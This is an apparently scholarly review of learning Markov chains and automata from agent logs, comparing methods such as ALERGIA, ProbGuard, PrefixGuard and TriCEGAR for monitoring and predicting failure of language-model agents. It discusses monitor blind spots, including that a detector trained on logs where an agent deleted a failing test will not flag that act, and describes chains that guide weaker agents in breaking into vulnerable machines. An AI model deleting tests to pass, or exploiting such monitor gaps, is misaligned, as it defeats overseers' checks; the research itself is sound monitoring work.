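LAR's estimates also depend on the bound. The table shows how they changed in the second configuration when Wang and colleagues loosened the bound. The simulated probability is 0.14 in every row.

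| Permitted bound | Rounds of refinement | States | LAR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 12 | 930 | 0.14 |
| 0.28 | 11 | 693 | 0.23 |
| 0.42 | 9 | 542 | 0.39 |
| 0.56 | 7 | 532 | 0.42 |

LAR stops as soon as the chain meets the bound, so a looser bound gives a smaller, less accurate chain. Such a chain is reasonable if the engineer only wants to know whether the probability is below the bound. But the last chain overestimates the risk threefold, so it would be a mistake to use it as a general model of the plant or to quote its probability as an estimate.

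Even in this case, the comparison was between a learned chain and a simulator, and covered one property in three configurations. It did not test the chain's other probabilities or the risk at the physical plant.

### What made these systems easier to model

The activities were easier to define than they are for a language-model agent. Brandirali and colleagues treat two log entries as the same activity if the same line of source code printed them, so a program's code largely determines its abstraction. For the water tank, four trends were enough. Numerical signals can still be difficult because standard automata learning requires a finite set of activities. Faghihi (2026) encountered this problem when learning state machines from simulations of an aircraft autopilot. An engineer can divide a signal's values into ranges and check the result against the original signal, but an agent's messages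 and tool results are mostly free text, which has no natural scale to divide.

Fixed control logic also makes the plant's behavior much more repetitive than an agent's. The first tank goes through its cycle about 20 times a day, and its control program responds to the same readings in the same way. Even so, Lin found only four of the plant's 16 sub-processes regular enough to model with a timed automaton. Agents choose their next step partly at random, and each new task can lead them through a different series of steps.

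Agents also increasingly work in parallel, which deterministic automata need many states to represent. If an agent starts three subagents that each take five steps in a fixed order, and their steps can interleave freely, the automaton needs a state for each combination of steps completed, or 6³ = 216 states. An engineer can avoid this by learning a separate model for each subagent, as Lin did for the parts of the plant, but these models would leave out any coordination between the subagents.

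Anomaly detection was easier in these systems than it is for AI agents because the researchers had a period of operation known to be normal and a list of the failures or attacks. Developers rarely have a set of agent runs known to be free of misbehaviour. If the training log includes runs in which the agent deleted a failing test, the model will have a transition for that action, and a detector that flags only transitions missing from the model will not flag it.

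LAR also relied on fast, inexpensive simulation. With Wang and colleagues' settings for the first plant configuration, testing whether a set of paths is likely enough to break the bound would take about 90 runs if the set's true probability were 0.05 below the bound. LAR may repeat this test in every round of refinement. A simulator can produce these runs easily, but each run of a coding agent could take hours and cost a lot of money.

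Long logs from a stable system were another advantage, although even industrial systems change. *Temporal phase shifts in SCADA networks* examines the traffic between industrial controllers and the central computers that supervise them. This traffic is highly periodic, but existing automata models had difficulty when its patterns changed over time. In many cases, the traffic switched abruptly between phases, each with its own pattern. The paper therefore proposes a method that detects the switches and a model that covers several phases. A new prompt or model version could similarly divide an agent's log into phases.

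## State merging applied to the logs of language-model agents

Three studies from 2026 apply state merging to language-model agents. One uses ALERGIA to learn how an agent breaks into test computers, another compares ALERGIA with a simpler automaton on twelve public datasets, and the third changes ALERGIA's test so that the algorithm merges states with a similar risk of failure. The amount of data ranges from about seven to about 50,000 recorded steps per learned state.

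### A security-testing agent

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues studied an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. The agent used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash and made 20 attempts of at most 20 turns on each of 12 machines from a public benchmark. The researchers learned a separate Markov chain for each machine.

The same language model also produced the abstraction, in three stages:

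1. It read the turns from all the runs in batches and proposed categories for the agent's actions and for their results. A result category combines how useful the output was with the part of the system it concerned.
2. It received the full list of categories and merged those with the same meaning.
3. It went through each run again and gave every turn one action category and one result category from the final list.

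The last turn of each run also records whether the attempt succeeded. Only the first stage needs a powerful model. A smaller model can do the third, so adding traces later takes relatively little compute. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do not measure whether the model would label the same turn the same way twice. Each label gets at least one state of its own, so inconsistent labels would split one real situation into several states.

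ALERGIA then learned the chains, using the AALpy version that labels states. Two of the chains have 57 and 41 states. The log for one machine contains at most 400 turns, so the states in these chains average at most about seven and ten visits respectively.

Twenty runs are too little data for ALERGIA's test. The paper doesn't give the merge parameter. At AALpy's default of 0.05, two nodes with seven visits each always merge, and two nodes that all 20 runs pass through merge unless some frequency differs by at least 0.61.

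The 57 states therefore probably come from the labels. This version of ALERGIA never merges nodes with different labels, so a log with 56 different action-result pairs would give 57 states, including the start, even if the test found no differences. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues argue that ALERGIA has an advantage over methods with one state per observation because it can infer hidden states from differences in later behaviour. The algorithm can do this, but it has little chance to with only 400 turns. The paper gives the number of states but not the number of labels, so readers can't compare the two to check whether ALERGIA found any hidden states.

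The transition probabilities are also uncertain. In the chain for one machine, the agent discovers a usable weakness and exploits it immediately in 30% of cases. Otherwise it keeps exploring, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues interpret as the agent choosing inefficiently more often than not. If each of the 20 runs reached this point once, the 30% is six runs, and the 95% confidence interval is 12% to 54%. All paths in this chain eventually lead to success, but if all 20 runs succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

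A chain with 57 states is hard to read, so the researchers reduced it to seven states by keeping only the shortest paths to success. They also reduced the 41-state chain to seven, by keeping the most probable transitions from each state and collapsing every group of states that can reach one another. They note that this second method can hide important steps. In their example, reading one file was important for success, but that step also appears inside a collapsed group.

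### Hints for weaker agents

The main experiment in *ATLAS* tests whether the learned chains can help a weaker agent. Two small language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, attempted each of the 12 machines five times with each type of hint.

| Hint | 8B model: successful runs | 14B model: successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 60 (5.0%) | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |
| Common path: the most common steps to success in the chain | 1 of 60 (1.7%) | 7 of 60 (11.7%) |
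| Minimal: two or three steps, written by a larger model from a summary of the chain | 5 of 60 (8.3%) | 7 of 60 (11.7%) |
| Guided: a longer guide with up to five steps, also by the larger model | 5 of 60 (8.3%) | 13 of 60 (21.7%) |
| Dynamic: one suggested action at a time | 17 of 60 (28.3%) | 23 of 60 (38.3%) |

In the dynamic mode, a program tracks the run's position in the chain. After each turn, the small model labels what happened, and the program moves to the matching state and suggests a promising next action. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say the mode succeeds because the small models have difficulty keeping track of where they are in a plan.

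The 8B model did slightly worse with the common path, succeeding once rather than three times. The paper suggests that these hints were too long for it, but a difference this size would arise by chance more than half the time. The improvement from dynamic hints is much too large to be chance, although it comes from only some of the machines. With these hints, the 14B model succeeded in 23 of 30 runs on six machines and never on the other six. The 8B model succeeded in 17 of 20 runs on four machines, but failed every time on one machine that it had broken into without hints.

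These results show that the chains contain useful information about how to break into the machines. They are weaker evidence that the states are right, because the small models attacked the same machines that the chains describe. The researchers also stored the stronger agent's most common commands for each type of action, so that the hints could include them. A list of steps copied from one successful run might have worked as well, but the researchers didn't try hints drawn directly from the raw traces. They also didn't try a chain with exactly one state per label, which would have shown whether state merging contributed anything. The dynamic mode also has rules against repetition and dead ends, which might help an agent even without a good model.

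The paper also does not report how well the chains predict new runs. The researchers leave probabilistic model checking to future work, along with a study of whether users understand the models.

### An automaton with one state per activity

Cho and colleagues had far more data, in twelve datasets of 184 to 8,337 traces each. Their own method builds the prefix tree and merges all nodes reached by the same activity, which gives one state per activity plus a start state. The coding agent's Markov chain with a single test state also has one state per activity. The method then removes every transition that occurs exactly once in the log, unless it is the only one leaving its state. It uses no statistical test.

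Since the current state is the last activity, the machine makes the same predictions as a bigram model, which uses only how often each activity follows the one before it. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they do not recover the automaton that generated the traces, and cite Gold's theorem as the reason. But the theorem doesn't apply to learners that use frequencies, such as ALERGIA.

Cho and colleagues earlier called the machine "provably minimal" in a workshop abstract, and in a June 2026 web article they based this claim on a classical theorem about minimal automata. They rightly dropped the claim from the latest version of the paper. These machines contain many loops, but the smallest deterministic automaton for a finite set of traces has none, because a loop would make it accept infinitely many traces.

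The method needs little data. If each of r transitions occurs in at least a share p of independent runs, then

N ≥ (1/p) · ln(r/δ)

traces are enough to observe all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For SWE-agent, with 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 690 traces. However, the method discards most transitions that occur only once. Requiring each transition to appear in at least two traces raises the number to about 920.

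This bound is far smaller than Clark and Thollard's because the states are fixed in advance. It guarantees only that the machine has the right set of transitions between activities, not that their probabilities are accurate. Learning transitions that occur in one run in 1,000 would require ten times as many traces.

Some of the evidence Cho and colleagues give for their machine follows from how the method works. They found the same number of states in every random split of the data and concluded that the structure is a property of the agent. But the number of states is always the number of activities plus one, so any split that contains every activity gives the same result. They also argued that three methods agree on the number of states. But one was a hidden Markov model whose number of states they had set to match their own, and another was ALERGIA with labelled states, which cannot return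 fewer states than there are activities.

The replay fitness of at least 0.997 shows only that nearly every pair of consecutive activities in the new traces also occurred in the old ones.

### Memory beyond the last activity

A bigram model describes an agent well only if the activities before the latest one don't help predict the next. Cho and colleagues tested this by estimating how many bits of uncertainty remain about the next activity when the previous ones are known.

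| Previous activities known | SWE-agent | SWE-smith (coding) | Mind2Web (web navigation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.16 | 1.98 | 1.69 |
| One | 1.06 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Three | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The figures for one known activity nearly equal the automaton's cross-entropy, which is 1.071 bits on SWE-agent and 0.638 on SWE-smith. Knowing more cannot increase the true uncertainty, so the rise on Mind2Web from 0.74 to 0.79 must come from estimation error.

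On SWE-agent, knowing the second-last activity removes a quarter of the uncertainty that remains once the last one is known, probably because of the log's format. About half of all steps are messages returned to the agent, nearly all with the same label. After such a message, the agent's own last action is the second-last activity, which the automaton's state does not record. The state is therefore the same whether the agent has just searched for a file, edited one or run a test.

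Cho and colleagues point out that the third-last activity adds almost nothing on the two coding datasets, and conclude that the last action mostly determines the agent's behaviour. But when the agent's actions alternate with identically labelled messages, the third-last activity is another of those messages. The agent's action before last is the fourth-last activity, which the table doesn't cover.

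Predictors with longer contexts show that earlier steps matter. A logistic regression on the last seven activities reached 0.687 bits on SWE-agent, compared with 0.79 bits for three activities. In a separate test with a different split, a small recurrent neural network reached 0.507 bits, less than half the automaton's cross-entropy. Histories that end in the same activity therefore often have different futures, and state merging is designed to find these differences.

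The paper also reports that adding the automaton's state to a predictor that already uses the last five activities lowers cross-entropy by 0.155 bits on average. That state is the last activity, which the predictor already has, so the improvement probably comes from how the smoothing combines the counts. For logistic regression, the same addition lowers cross-entropy by only 0.019 bits.

### ALERGIA and k-tails on the same datasets

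Cho and colleagues ran ALERGIA with labelled states and a merge parameter of 0.005, the only value they tried. The table lists the datasets by size and also includes the k-tails method.

| Dataset | Task | Traces | One state per activity, plus start | ALERGIA | k-tails, k = 1 | k-tails, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Teams of agents | 184 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 21 |
| SWE-smith | Coding | 500 | 10 | 10 | 23 | 54 |
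| Mind2Web | Web navigation | 500 | 8 | 8 | 35 | 96 |
| tau2-bench airline | Customer service | 800 | 18 | 23 | 38 | 732 |
| ATBench | Agent safety | 1,000 | 15 | 15 | – | – |
| tau2-bench retail | Customer service | 1,824 | 19 | 25 | 47 | 875 |
| tau2-bench telecom | Customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 75 | 211 | Timed out |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 2,000 | 25 | 35 | 75 | 333 |
| OSWorld | Desktop computer use | 2,166 | 27 | 31 | – | – |
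| AgentNet | Desktop computer use | 5,000 | 25 | 45 | 25 | 1,544 |
| GUI-Odyssey | Phone apps | 7,735 | 7 | 24 | 70 | 803 |
| WebArena | Web navigation | 8,337 | 25 | 149 | 25 | 164 |

ALERGIA found at most five extra states on the datasets with up to 1,000 traces, but between 17 and 124 on the three largest. The test becomes more sensitive with more data because its threshold narrows. Cho and colleagues say that it becomes more conservative, and they treat the extra states as overestimates. Separating more states is right if the differences between them are real, and the entropy figures suggest that some are, at least on SWE-agent.

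Some of the extra states could still be artefacts of the fixed merge parameter or, on tau2-bench, of pooling four language models' runs on the same tasks. Comparing cross-entropy on new traces would show whether the extra states improve prediction. The paper reports this measure for RPNI, n-gram models and neural networks, but not for ALERGIA.

ALERGIA can also miss differences. On SWE-smith it returned the minimum of ten states, even though the second-last activity reduces the uncertainty by 0.08 bits. The 500 traces contain 442 different sequences, so the branches of the prefix tree soon reach nodes with only one or two visits each, which ALERGIA almost always merges.

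The k-tails method has the opposite problem. It merges two nodes only if their next k steps match exactly, so a rare continuation seen after only one of them keeps them separate. With k = 2, it produced hundreds of states on most of the larger datasets, and its replay fitness on tau2-bench airline fell to 0.77. With k = 1, it produced only 25 states on AgentNet and WebArena, the same number as the simple automaton.

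### Predicting failure and the next step

To predict whether a run would fail, Cho and colleagues replayed it through a machine and gave a classifier features of each state, such as how often the agent visited it, how long the messages were and how many errors occurred. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a failed run a higher risk than a successful one. With the same features and classifier for both machines, the simple automaton had a higher AUROC than ALERGIA's on eight of nine datasets in cross-validation and an equal AUROC on the ninth.

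The paper explains this by dilution, meaning that ALERGIA's extra states leave fewer observations for each state. The results for individual datasets do not fit that explanation well:

| Dataset | Extra states in ALERGIA's machine | AUROC, simple automaton | AUROC, ALERGIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 0 | 0.685 | 0.653 |
| tau2-bench airline | 5 | 0.792 | 0.664 |
| tau2-bench retail | 6 | 0.713 | 0.576 |
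| SWE-agent | 10 | 0.790 | 0.709 |
| AgentNet | 20 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| tau2-bench telecom | 32 | 0.923 | 0.748 |
| WebArena | 124 | 0.864 | 0.844 |

On WebArena, 124 extra states made the result only 0.02 worse, while on tau2-bench retail, six extra states made it 0.14 worse. ALERGIA did worse even on SWE-smith, where both machines have ten states and should be nearly identical. If the state counts were the same in this experiment as in the main comparison, something else must have contributed, such as how the program assigned messages to ALERGIA's states.

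With a richer set of features, the simple automaton reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new telecom runs. It also did better than ProbGuard, although ProbGuard was run without the hand-written safety conditions it normally relies on. Many of the added features, such as message lengths and error rates, come from the raw log and are not part of the automaton. The results therefore show that sorting this information by activity is useful, but they do not show that the transition probabilities are right.

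The automaton also serves as a monitor that stops runs when they cycle through the same states too often. On SWE-agent, it stopped runs about a third of the way through, on average. Of the stopped runs, 85.9% were failures, compared with 84.3% of all runs, so stopping runs at random would have been almost as accurate.

As in *ATLAS*, short hints about the current step helped a language model more than a description of the full machine. On tau2-bench retail, a model predicted the agent's next action correctly 27.6% of the time from the trace alone and 52.2% when it also received the full machine. With only the probabilities of the next action and a few common continuations, it was right 65.1% of the time. With an existing method that gives the model typical action sequences from successful runs, it was right 52.9% of the time.

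The paper reports that the automaton correctly predicts all 5,500 test steps on SWE-smith. That is hard to believe, since knowing the last activity still leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty about the next one, and the recurrent network correctly predicted only 86% of the same steps.

### One machine for four language models

The tau2-bench runs come from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cho and colleagues built one machine from all four models' traces and found that its replay fitness was 1.000 for each model. They concluded that the structure of an agent's behaviour depends more on the surrounding software than on the language model.

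A machine that includes the transitions of all four models should pass this test, so it is more informative to replay one model's traces through a machine built from another's. In this second test, the average fitness was 0.962 for airline, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, which indicates that the models use mostly the same transitions. They have the same tools, and the conversation format largely determines whose turn comes next.

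However, the models don't use these transitions equally often, which matters for predicting failure. A predictor trained on one model's runs had an average AUROC of 0.877 on that model's other runs and 0.786 on the other models' runs. For one pair of models in the retail tasks, it was only 0.54. The probability of an unwanted action computed from the combined machine would be an average over the four models, which could be wrong for each of them.

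### Merging states by their risk of failure

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted ALERGIA to warn of failures while an agent is still running. They used about 62,000 runs of 39 language models on four benchmarks. A small neural network sorts the steps into 16 or 32 kinds of event. The researchers trained it together with a recurrent network that predicts whether the run will fail within a chosen number of steps. The kinds have no names or fixed meanings, and one kind can include several different actions.

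Each node of the prefix tree stores the share of runs that failed within the chosen number of steps after reaching it. The algorithm merges two nodes if these shares differ by less than ALERGIA's usual threshold at the 0.05 level, and if the same holds for the nodes that follow them. It processes the most visited node first and tries to merge it with the state that has the closest share of failed runs, much like the improvements in FlexFringe.

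The resulting automaton models the risk of eventual failure, not what the agent will do next. Suppose that 40% of the coding agent's submissions fail, whether it submits after the first test or a later one. The two test states would then have the same risk and would merge, even though the agent submits from them at different rates. The automaton has no transition probabilities, so it does not show how likely the agent is to submit.

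The next table gives the results for predicting failure within three steps. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the predicted risks rank the moments shortly before a failure above all other moments. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| Benchmark | Training runs | States | AUPRC, recurrent network | AUPRC, automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 4,233 | 23.7 | 0.836 | 0.776 |
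| tau2-bench | 7,583 | 14.0 | 0.699 | 0.638 |
| SkillsBench | 7,666 | 10.0 | 0.591 | 0.506 |
| TerminalBench | 24,077 | 17.7 | 0.556 | 0.398 |

The state counts are averages over three training runs. The automata kept 90.9% of the network's score on average over all benchmarks and warning periods, but only 72% on TerminalBench in this table. On three of the four benchmarks, they scored higher than automata that RPNI learned from the same events. These events suited RPNI better than the datasets of Cho and colleagues did, because RPNI could use the failure labels to reject merges that contradicted them.

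A model that ranks runs well by risk doesn't necessarily give useful warnings. Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold to allow false alarms on about 10% of successful runs. On SkillsBench, the recurrent network then warned of 74% of failures, while the automaton warned of 39%. Some of the WebArena automata never gave a warning, because too many successful runs passed through their riskiest states. Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the method works on new tasks.

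Huang and colleagues also used model checking on one of the tau2-bench automata. They wrote five rules for the retail agent, for example that it may cancel only pending orders and must send refunds to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. They added the relevant tool calls to the automaton's transitions and looked for paths that break a rule. Merging can create paths that no agent took, so they checked each violation against the original trace before counting it. Of the 265 runs that passed the benchmark, 21 broke at least one rule, as did 19 of the 94 that failed.

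The violations are real, but a program could have found them by checking the rules directly on the 359 traces. The automaton helped by organising the search and showing where in a run the violations occur. It has no transition probabilities, so it can't give the probability that a future run will break a rule.

A merged state can combine runs with different risks of failure. Another of their rules requires the agent to read the customer's data between any two changes to it. In one state of the automaton, the average risk of failure within three steps was 0.14, but it was 0.31 for runs that had broken this rule and 0.10 for runs that had followed it and were ready for another change. The automaton could not distinguish these runs by itself, because its events do not record whether a step read the data or changed it.

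## Agent models whose states are fixed in advance

An engineer who already knows that a distinction matters, such as whether the agent has read a customer's data since last changing it, can build it into the states. Usually the engineer writes a short list of predicates, yes-or-no conditions on the situation, and treats each combination of answers as a state. Learning then only means counting how often the agent moves from one state to another. Some methods get their states from clustering or a decision tree instead, but they also fix the states before counting.

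### What fixed states save and what they assume

For the coding agent, the last activity and the predicate "more than one edit so far" are enough to distinguish all six states of the automaton. Twenty runs were too few for ALERGIA to tell the first test from later ones. With the states given, the same runs estimate the two submission rates, 0.3 and 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.10 each. These estimates are imprecise, but the model has the right structure. The advantage shrinks with each added predicate, which can double the number of states, and ten predicates can produce up to 1,024.

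In return, the engineer has to assume that the chosen states contain everything relevant about the past. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) calls this assumption abstract Markovness. Given the current state and action, the rest of the transcript must add no information about the next state, and the transition probabilities must stay the same throughout the run. One of the paper's example predicates is "an irreversible call has executed", which, once true, stays true until the run ends. Fixed states can therefore record distant events, provided that someone listed those events in advance. State merging instead uses the log to find which histories need separate states.

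### ProbGuard's household robot

ProbGuard, a monitor by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, uses hand-written predicates to predict danger. In their worked example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. From the state with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 recorded steps, so the Markov chain gives that transition a probability of 0.17.

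ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every transition that the developer's rules permit, including those that never occurred. If the robot visited a state six times and three next states are possible, an unsafe one that it never entered gets a probability of 1/9. This smoothing alone puts the estimated probability of staying safe below 0.9.

While the robot works, the monitor looks up the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state from its current state. If this probability is below a chosen threshold, the monitor either stops the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt that includes the rule at risk and the evidence. The table shows the results on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini controlling the robot and a chain learned from 30 runs of each task.

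| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping runs at random would reduce unsafe and completed runs by the same proportion. At a threshold of 0.9, stopping cut unsafe runs by 94% and completed runs by 82%. The monitor therefore did better than random stopping, but most of the improvement in safety came from preventing the robot from finishing its tasks. Warnings worked much better. Compared with stopping at a threshold of 0.5, they led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed ones, with about as many runs that were neither.

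The success of the warnings is weaker evidence for the probabilities behind them, because each warning reminds the language model of the safety rule, and that reminder might help at any moment. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues did not compare their warnings with the same reminder given at random steps or at every step.

The stove example also shows how easily the memory assumption fails. While the robot is away with the stove on, the state is the same after one minute as after nine, so the predicted risk stays the same even though the real risk rises as the deadline approaches. Adding predicates for elapsed time would correct this. The driving version of ProbGuard already does something similar by adding a countdown to the state for rules such as "start moving within ten seconds of a green light".

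### False alarms in driving

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no language model. ProbGuard warned of the violation in all seven test scenarios. On safe runs, its false-alarm rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

The monitor's longest warning came 38.66 seconds before a collision, at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold it also raised an alarm on every safe run. At a threshold of 0.3, its longest warning was 15.84 seconds, and in three of the seven scenarios it gave less than a second's notice.

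These rates allow a rough check on the probabilities. If the probabilities were accurate, at most half of the runs that fell below 0.5 would end safely, so violations would be at least as common as false alarms. Since 75% of safe runs set off false alarms, at least 43% of all runs in those scenarios would have to end in a violation. The paper doesn't report how many did, so readers can't tell whether the estimates were accurate or far too pessimistic.

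### Thirty traces and the guarantee

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also used the bounds of Bazille and colleagues to calculate how many traces they would need to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. For the household tasks, a guarantee that covers all CTL properties requires between 530 and 100,000 traces. They could not get this guarantee for driving, where the weaker guarantee for a single property requires 185 to 1,016 traces. They used 30 traces per scenario in both domains, and say that they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with realistic amounts of data rather than certify the models.

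With 30 independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the estimate of the overall failure rate only to within 0.25, which is larger than the gap between neighbouring thresholds in the table. The household runs may also provide less information than the same number of independent runs, because the language model ran at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness.

The weaker guarantee also covers only the probability of failure from the start of a run, which a counted chain gets right even if its states are badly chosen. The monitor needs the probability from the current state, which does depend on the choice of states. For example, the coding agent's single-test chain gave the correct mean number of tests from the start of a run, but not after a return to editing. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that neither guarantee covers errors caused by an inadequate abstraction.

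### ProbGuard without its predicates

Cho and colleagues compared their own failure predictor with their reimplementation of ProbGuard on five datasets of agent traces. The datasets had no safety predicates, so the team used the last activity as the state and treated the activities most typical of failed runs as unsafe. They tried 20 combinations of settings and reported the best for each dataset.

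| Dataset | AUROC, ProbGuard without predicates | AUROC, features of Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | 0.709 | 0.941 |
| tau2-bench airline | 0.723 | 0.864 |
| tau2-bench retail | 0.566 | 0.779 |
| SWE-agent | 0.683 | 0.799 |
| SWE-smith | 0.525 | 0.703 |
| Mean | 0.641 | 0.817 |

Picking the best of 20 settings favours ProbGuard, but removing the predicates removes the part of the method that encodes what is dangerous. The test also measures task failure rather than danger, and a coding agent that fails its task has usually done nothing unsafe. The result is best read as a warning that ProbGuard needs good predicates, and it comes from researchers with a competing method.

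The gap likely comes from the extra information that Cho and colleagues' features take from the raw log. They attribute part of it to their more meaningful states, but both methods had one state per activity in this test, so the states can't explain it. In a separate comparison on SWE-agent, a score based only on how transition probabilities differ between successful and failed runs reached an AUROC of 0.626, while the full features reached 0.813. But on SWE-smith, the two were almost equal, at 0.711 and 0.718.

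### TraceToChain and the success curve

Clustering removes the need to write predicates. TraceToChain, a program from Tran-Truong and Le's *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), represents each step as a list of numbers, such as codes for its tool type and error, and groups similar steps into states. It chooses the number of groups that separates the steps most clearly. It then counts the transitions between states, adds 1 to each count, and gives every run one of two final states, success or failure.

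Let Q be the table of transition probabilities between the intermediate states, r the list of probabilities of moving from each of them straight to success, and s the starting state written as a row with a single 1. The probability of success within d steps is

R(d) = s (I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(d−1)) r = s (I − Q^d)(I − Q)⁻¹ r.

Each term in the sum is the probability of succeeding at one step. Suppose that 80% of the coding agent's submissions are correct and each test counts as a step. The agent succeeds right after the first test with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If it reaches a later test, it succeeds right after that test with probability 0.48. It therefore succeeds within two tests with probability 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.48 = 0.576. With no limit on the number of tests, the probability is 0.8.

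If an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts and attempts are independent, two attempts at the same task both succeed with probability 0.8² = 0.64. If the agent instead always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the others, that probability is 0.8. Tran-Truong and Le suggest comparing the observed rate with the one computed under independence. If the observed rate is much higher, this indicates that the runs do not all come from one fixed chain.

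### Testing the memory assumption

TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes two tests. The first uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the number of steps to success in the chain and in the log. The second uses Akaike's criterion to compare the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states.

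Tran-Truong and Le tried both tests on artificial traces. Both tests accepted the model on all 30 sets from a first-order chain. On 15 sets from a second-order chain, Akaike's criterion detected the problem every time, while the success-time test never did.

The coding agent would produce the opposite result, because an edit comes before every test. The last two activities are therefore "edit, test" at the first test and at every later one, so a second-order chain fits no better than a first-order chain. Akaike's criterion would select the single-test chain even though its rate is wrong at every test. The success-time test can detect the error if every submission counts as a success, because 30% of runs submit after the first test and the chain predicts 46%. With 200 runs, this gap of 0.16 is well above the threshold of about 0.10. With 50 runs, the threshold is about 0.19, so the wrong chain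 would usually pass the success-time test too.

A pass means only that the log contains too little evidence of the kinds of error the tests check for. It doesn't prove that the chain is right, and it gives no information about distinctions that the clustering removed.

In their main experiment, Tran-Truong and Le generated seven sets of 400 traces, fitted a chain to half of each set and compared its success curve with that of the other half. The largest gap at any number of steps was 0.053, and all seven chains passed the tests. This gap is within sampling error, since a success rate measured over 200 runs has a 95% margin of error of up to 0.07.

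The sets are named after real agent designs such as ReAct and AutoGPT, but the traces are synthetic and come from true Markov chains. The experiment therefore assumes the Markov property, which is in doubt for real agents. Clustering was also easy, because each kind of step had its own feature, equal to 1 for that kind and 0 for the others, with added noise of only 0.08. The results show that the program can recover a Markov chain from traces generated by one. Tran-Truong and Le say that this does not prove that real agent traces are Markov, and they leave SWE-bench and tau-bench logs to future work.

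In Cho and colleagues' measurements of SWE-agent, the second-last activity reduces the uncertainty about the next one by 0.26 bits, so a first-order chain over activities is wrong. Whether Akaike's criterion would reject it depends on the size of the log and on how the program counts parameters. SWE-agent has 24 activities and about 56 steps per run. If the program counts parameters for every possible pair of activities, the second-order chain has about 13,800 more than the first-order chain, and the criterion would accept the first-order chain on logs of up to nearly 1,400 runs. If it counts only the pairs that occur in the log, about 120 runs would be enough to reject the first-order chain.

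A chain that fails the test can still be useful. Using the last two activities instead of one improves next-step prediction on SWE-agent, but when Cho and colleagues made the same change to their anomaly features, the mean AUROC for predicting failure fell by 0.021.

### AgentGuard and TriCEGAR

Some agents already have explicit states in their software. RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent, moves between stages such as understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) uses these stages as the states of a Markov decision process that a monitor updates while the agent runs. The model checker Storm then recomputes quantities such as the highest probability of a successful fix. The paper is a proof of concept and doesn't measure how accurate the probabilities are. Koohestani lists having to define the states by hand as a limitation.

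*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant to spare developers from writing the predicates that define an agent's states, though they still choose which variables to record. The program records these variables at every tool call, such as the number of files written or whether the tests passed, and grows a decision tree that predicts the next tool. At each branch, it chooses the question that most reduces uncertainty about that tool, and it stops when no question reduces the uncertainty by more than a set minimum. The ends of the branches become the states.

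For the coding agent, knowing whether there has been more than one edit removes 0.066 bits of uncertainty about what follows a test. With 20 runs, an irrelevant variable would do as well by chance about one time in twenty, so a tree that can choose among dozens of variables will probably find one that seems informative only by chance. Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues warn that the trees can overfit, and recommend limiting their size and checking them on new traces.

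The tree also predicts only the next step. Since a test follows every edit, splitting the edit state cannot improve the prediction, and the first edit shares a state with all later ones. A Markov chain estimated by counting transitions between these states would therefore lose the number of earlier tests at each edit. Its submission rate would again be 0.46 at every test, even though the tree had correctly split the test state.

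The planned remedy is to split a state whenever model checking finds a suspicious path that no trace in the log supports. The prototype does not include this step yet. As described, the step would also select questions by how well they predict the next tool, so it could not split the edit state. The paper's appendix mentions grouping situations by the rest of the trace instead, which would work here and is close to state merging.

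TriCEGAR's Markov decision process assigns probabilities to the results of using a tool but leaves the choice of tool open. The prototype computes the highest possible probability of success and the lowest possible probability of failure, which both describe an agent that always chooses the best tool. The paper calls such bounds conservative risk indicators, but a cautious user would want the lowest probability of success and the highest probability of failure. None of these bounds estimates how often the actual agent fails.

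The only demonstration used 1,000 normal traces of randomly generated file reads and writes, and another 1,000 with deliberate anomalies. The program detected traces of unusual length and traces with an unusual balance of reads and writes, but it also raised many false alarms for the second kind. The paper gives no rates. A random generator of file operations is also a poor substitute for a language-model agent.

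### When merging could add something

Fixed states work better when the log is small and the question is about a known danger. Thirty runs are too few to infer many hidden states, but enough to estimate roughly how often a robot walks away from a hot stove. Fixed states also suit agents like RepairAgent, whose software defines its stages, although the probabilities within a stage may depend on what happened earlier.

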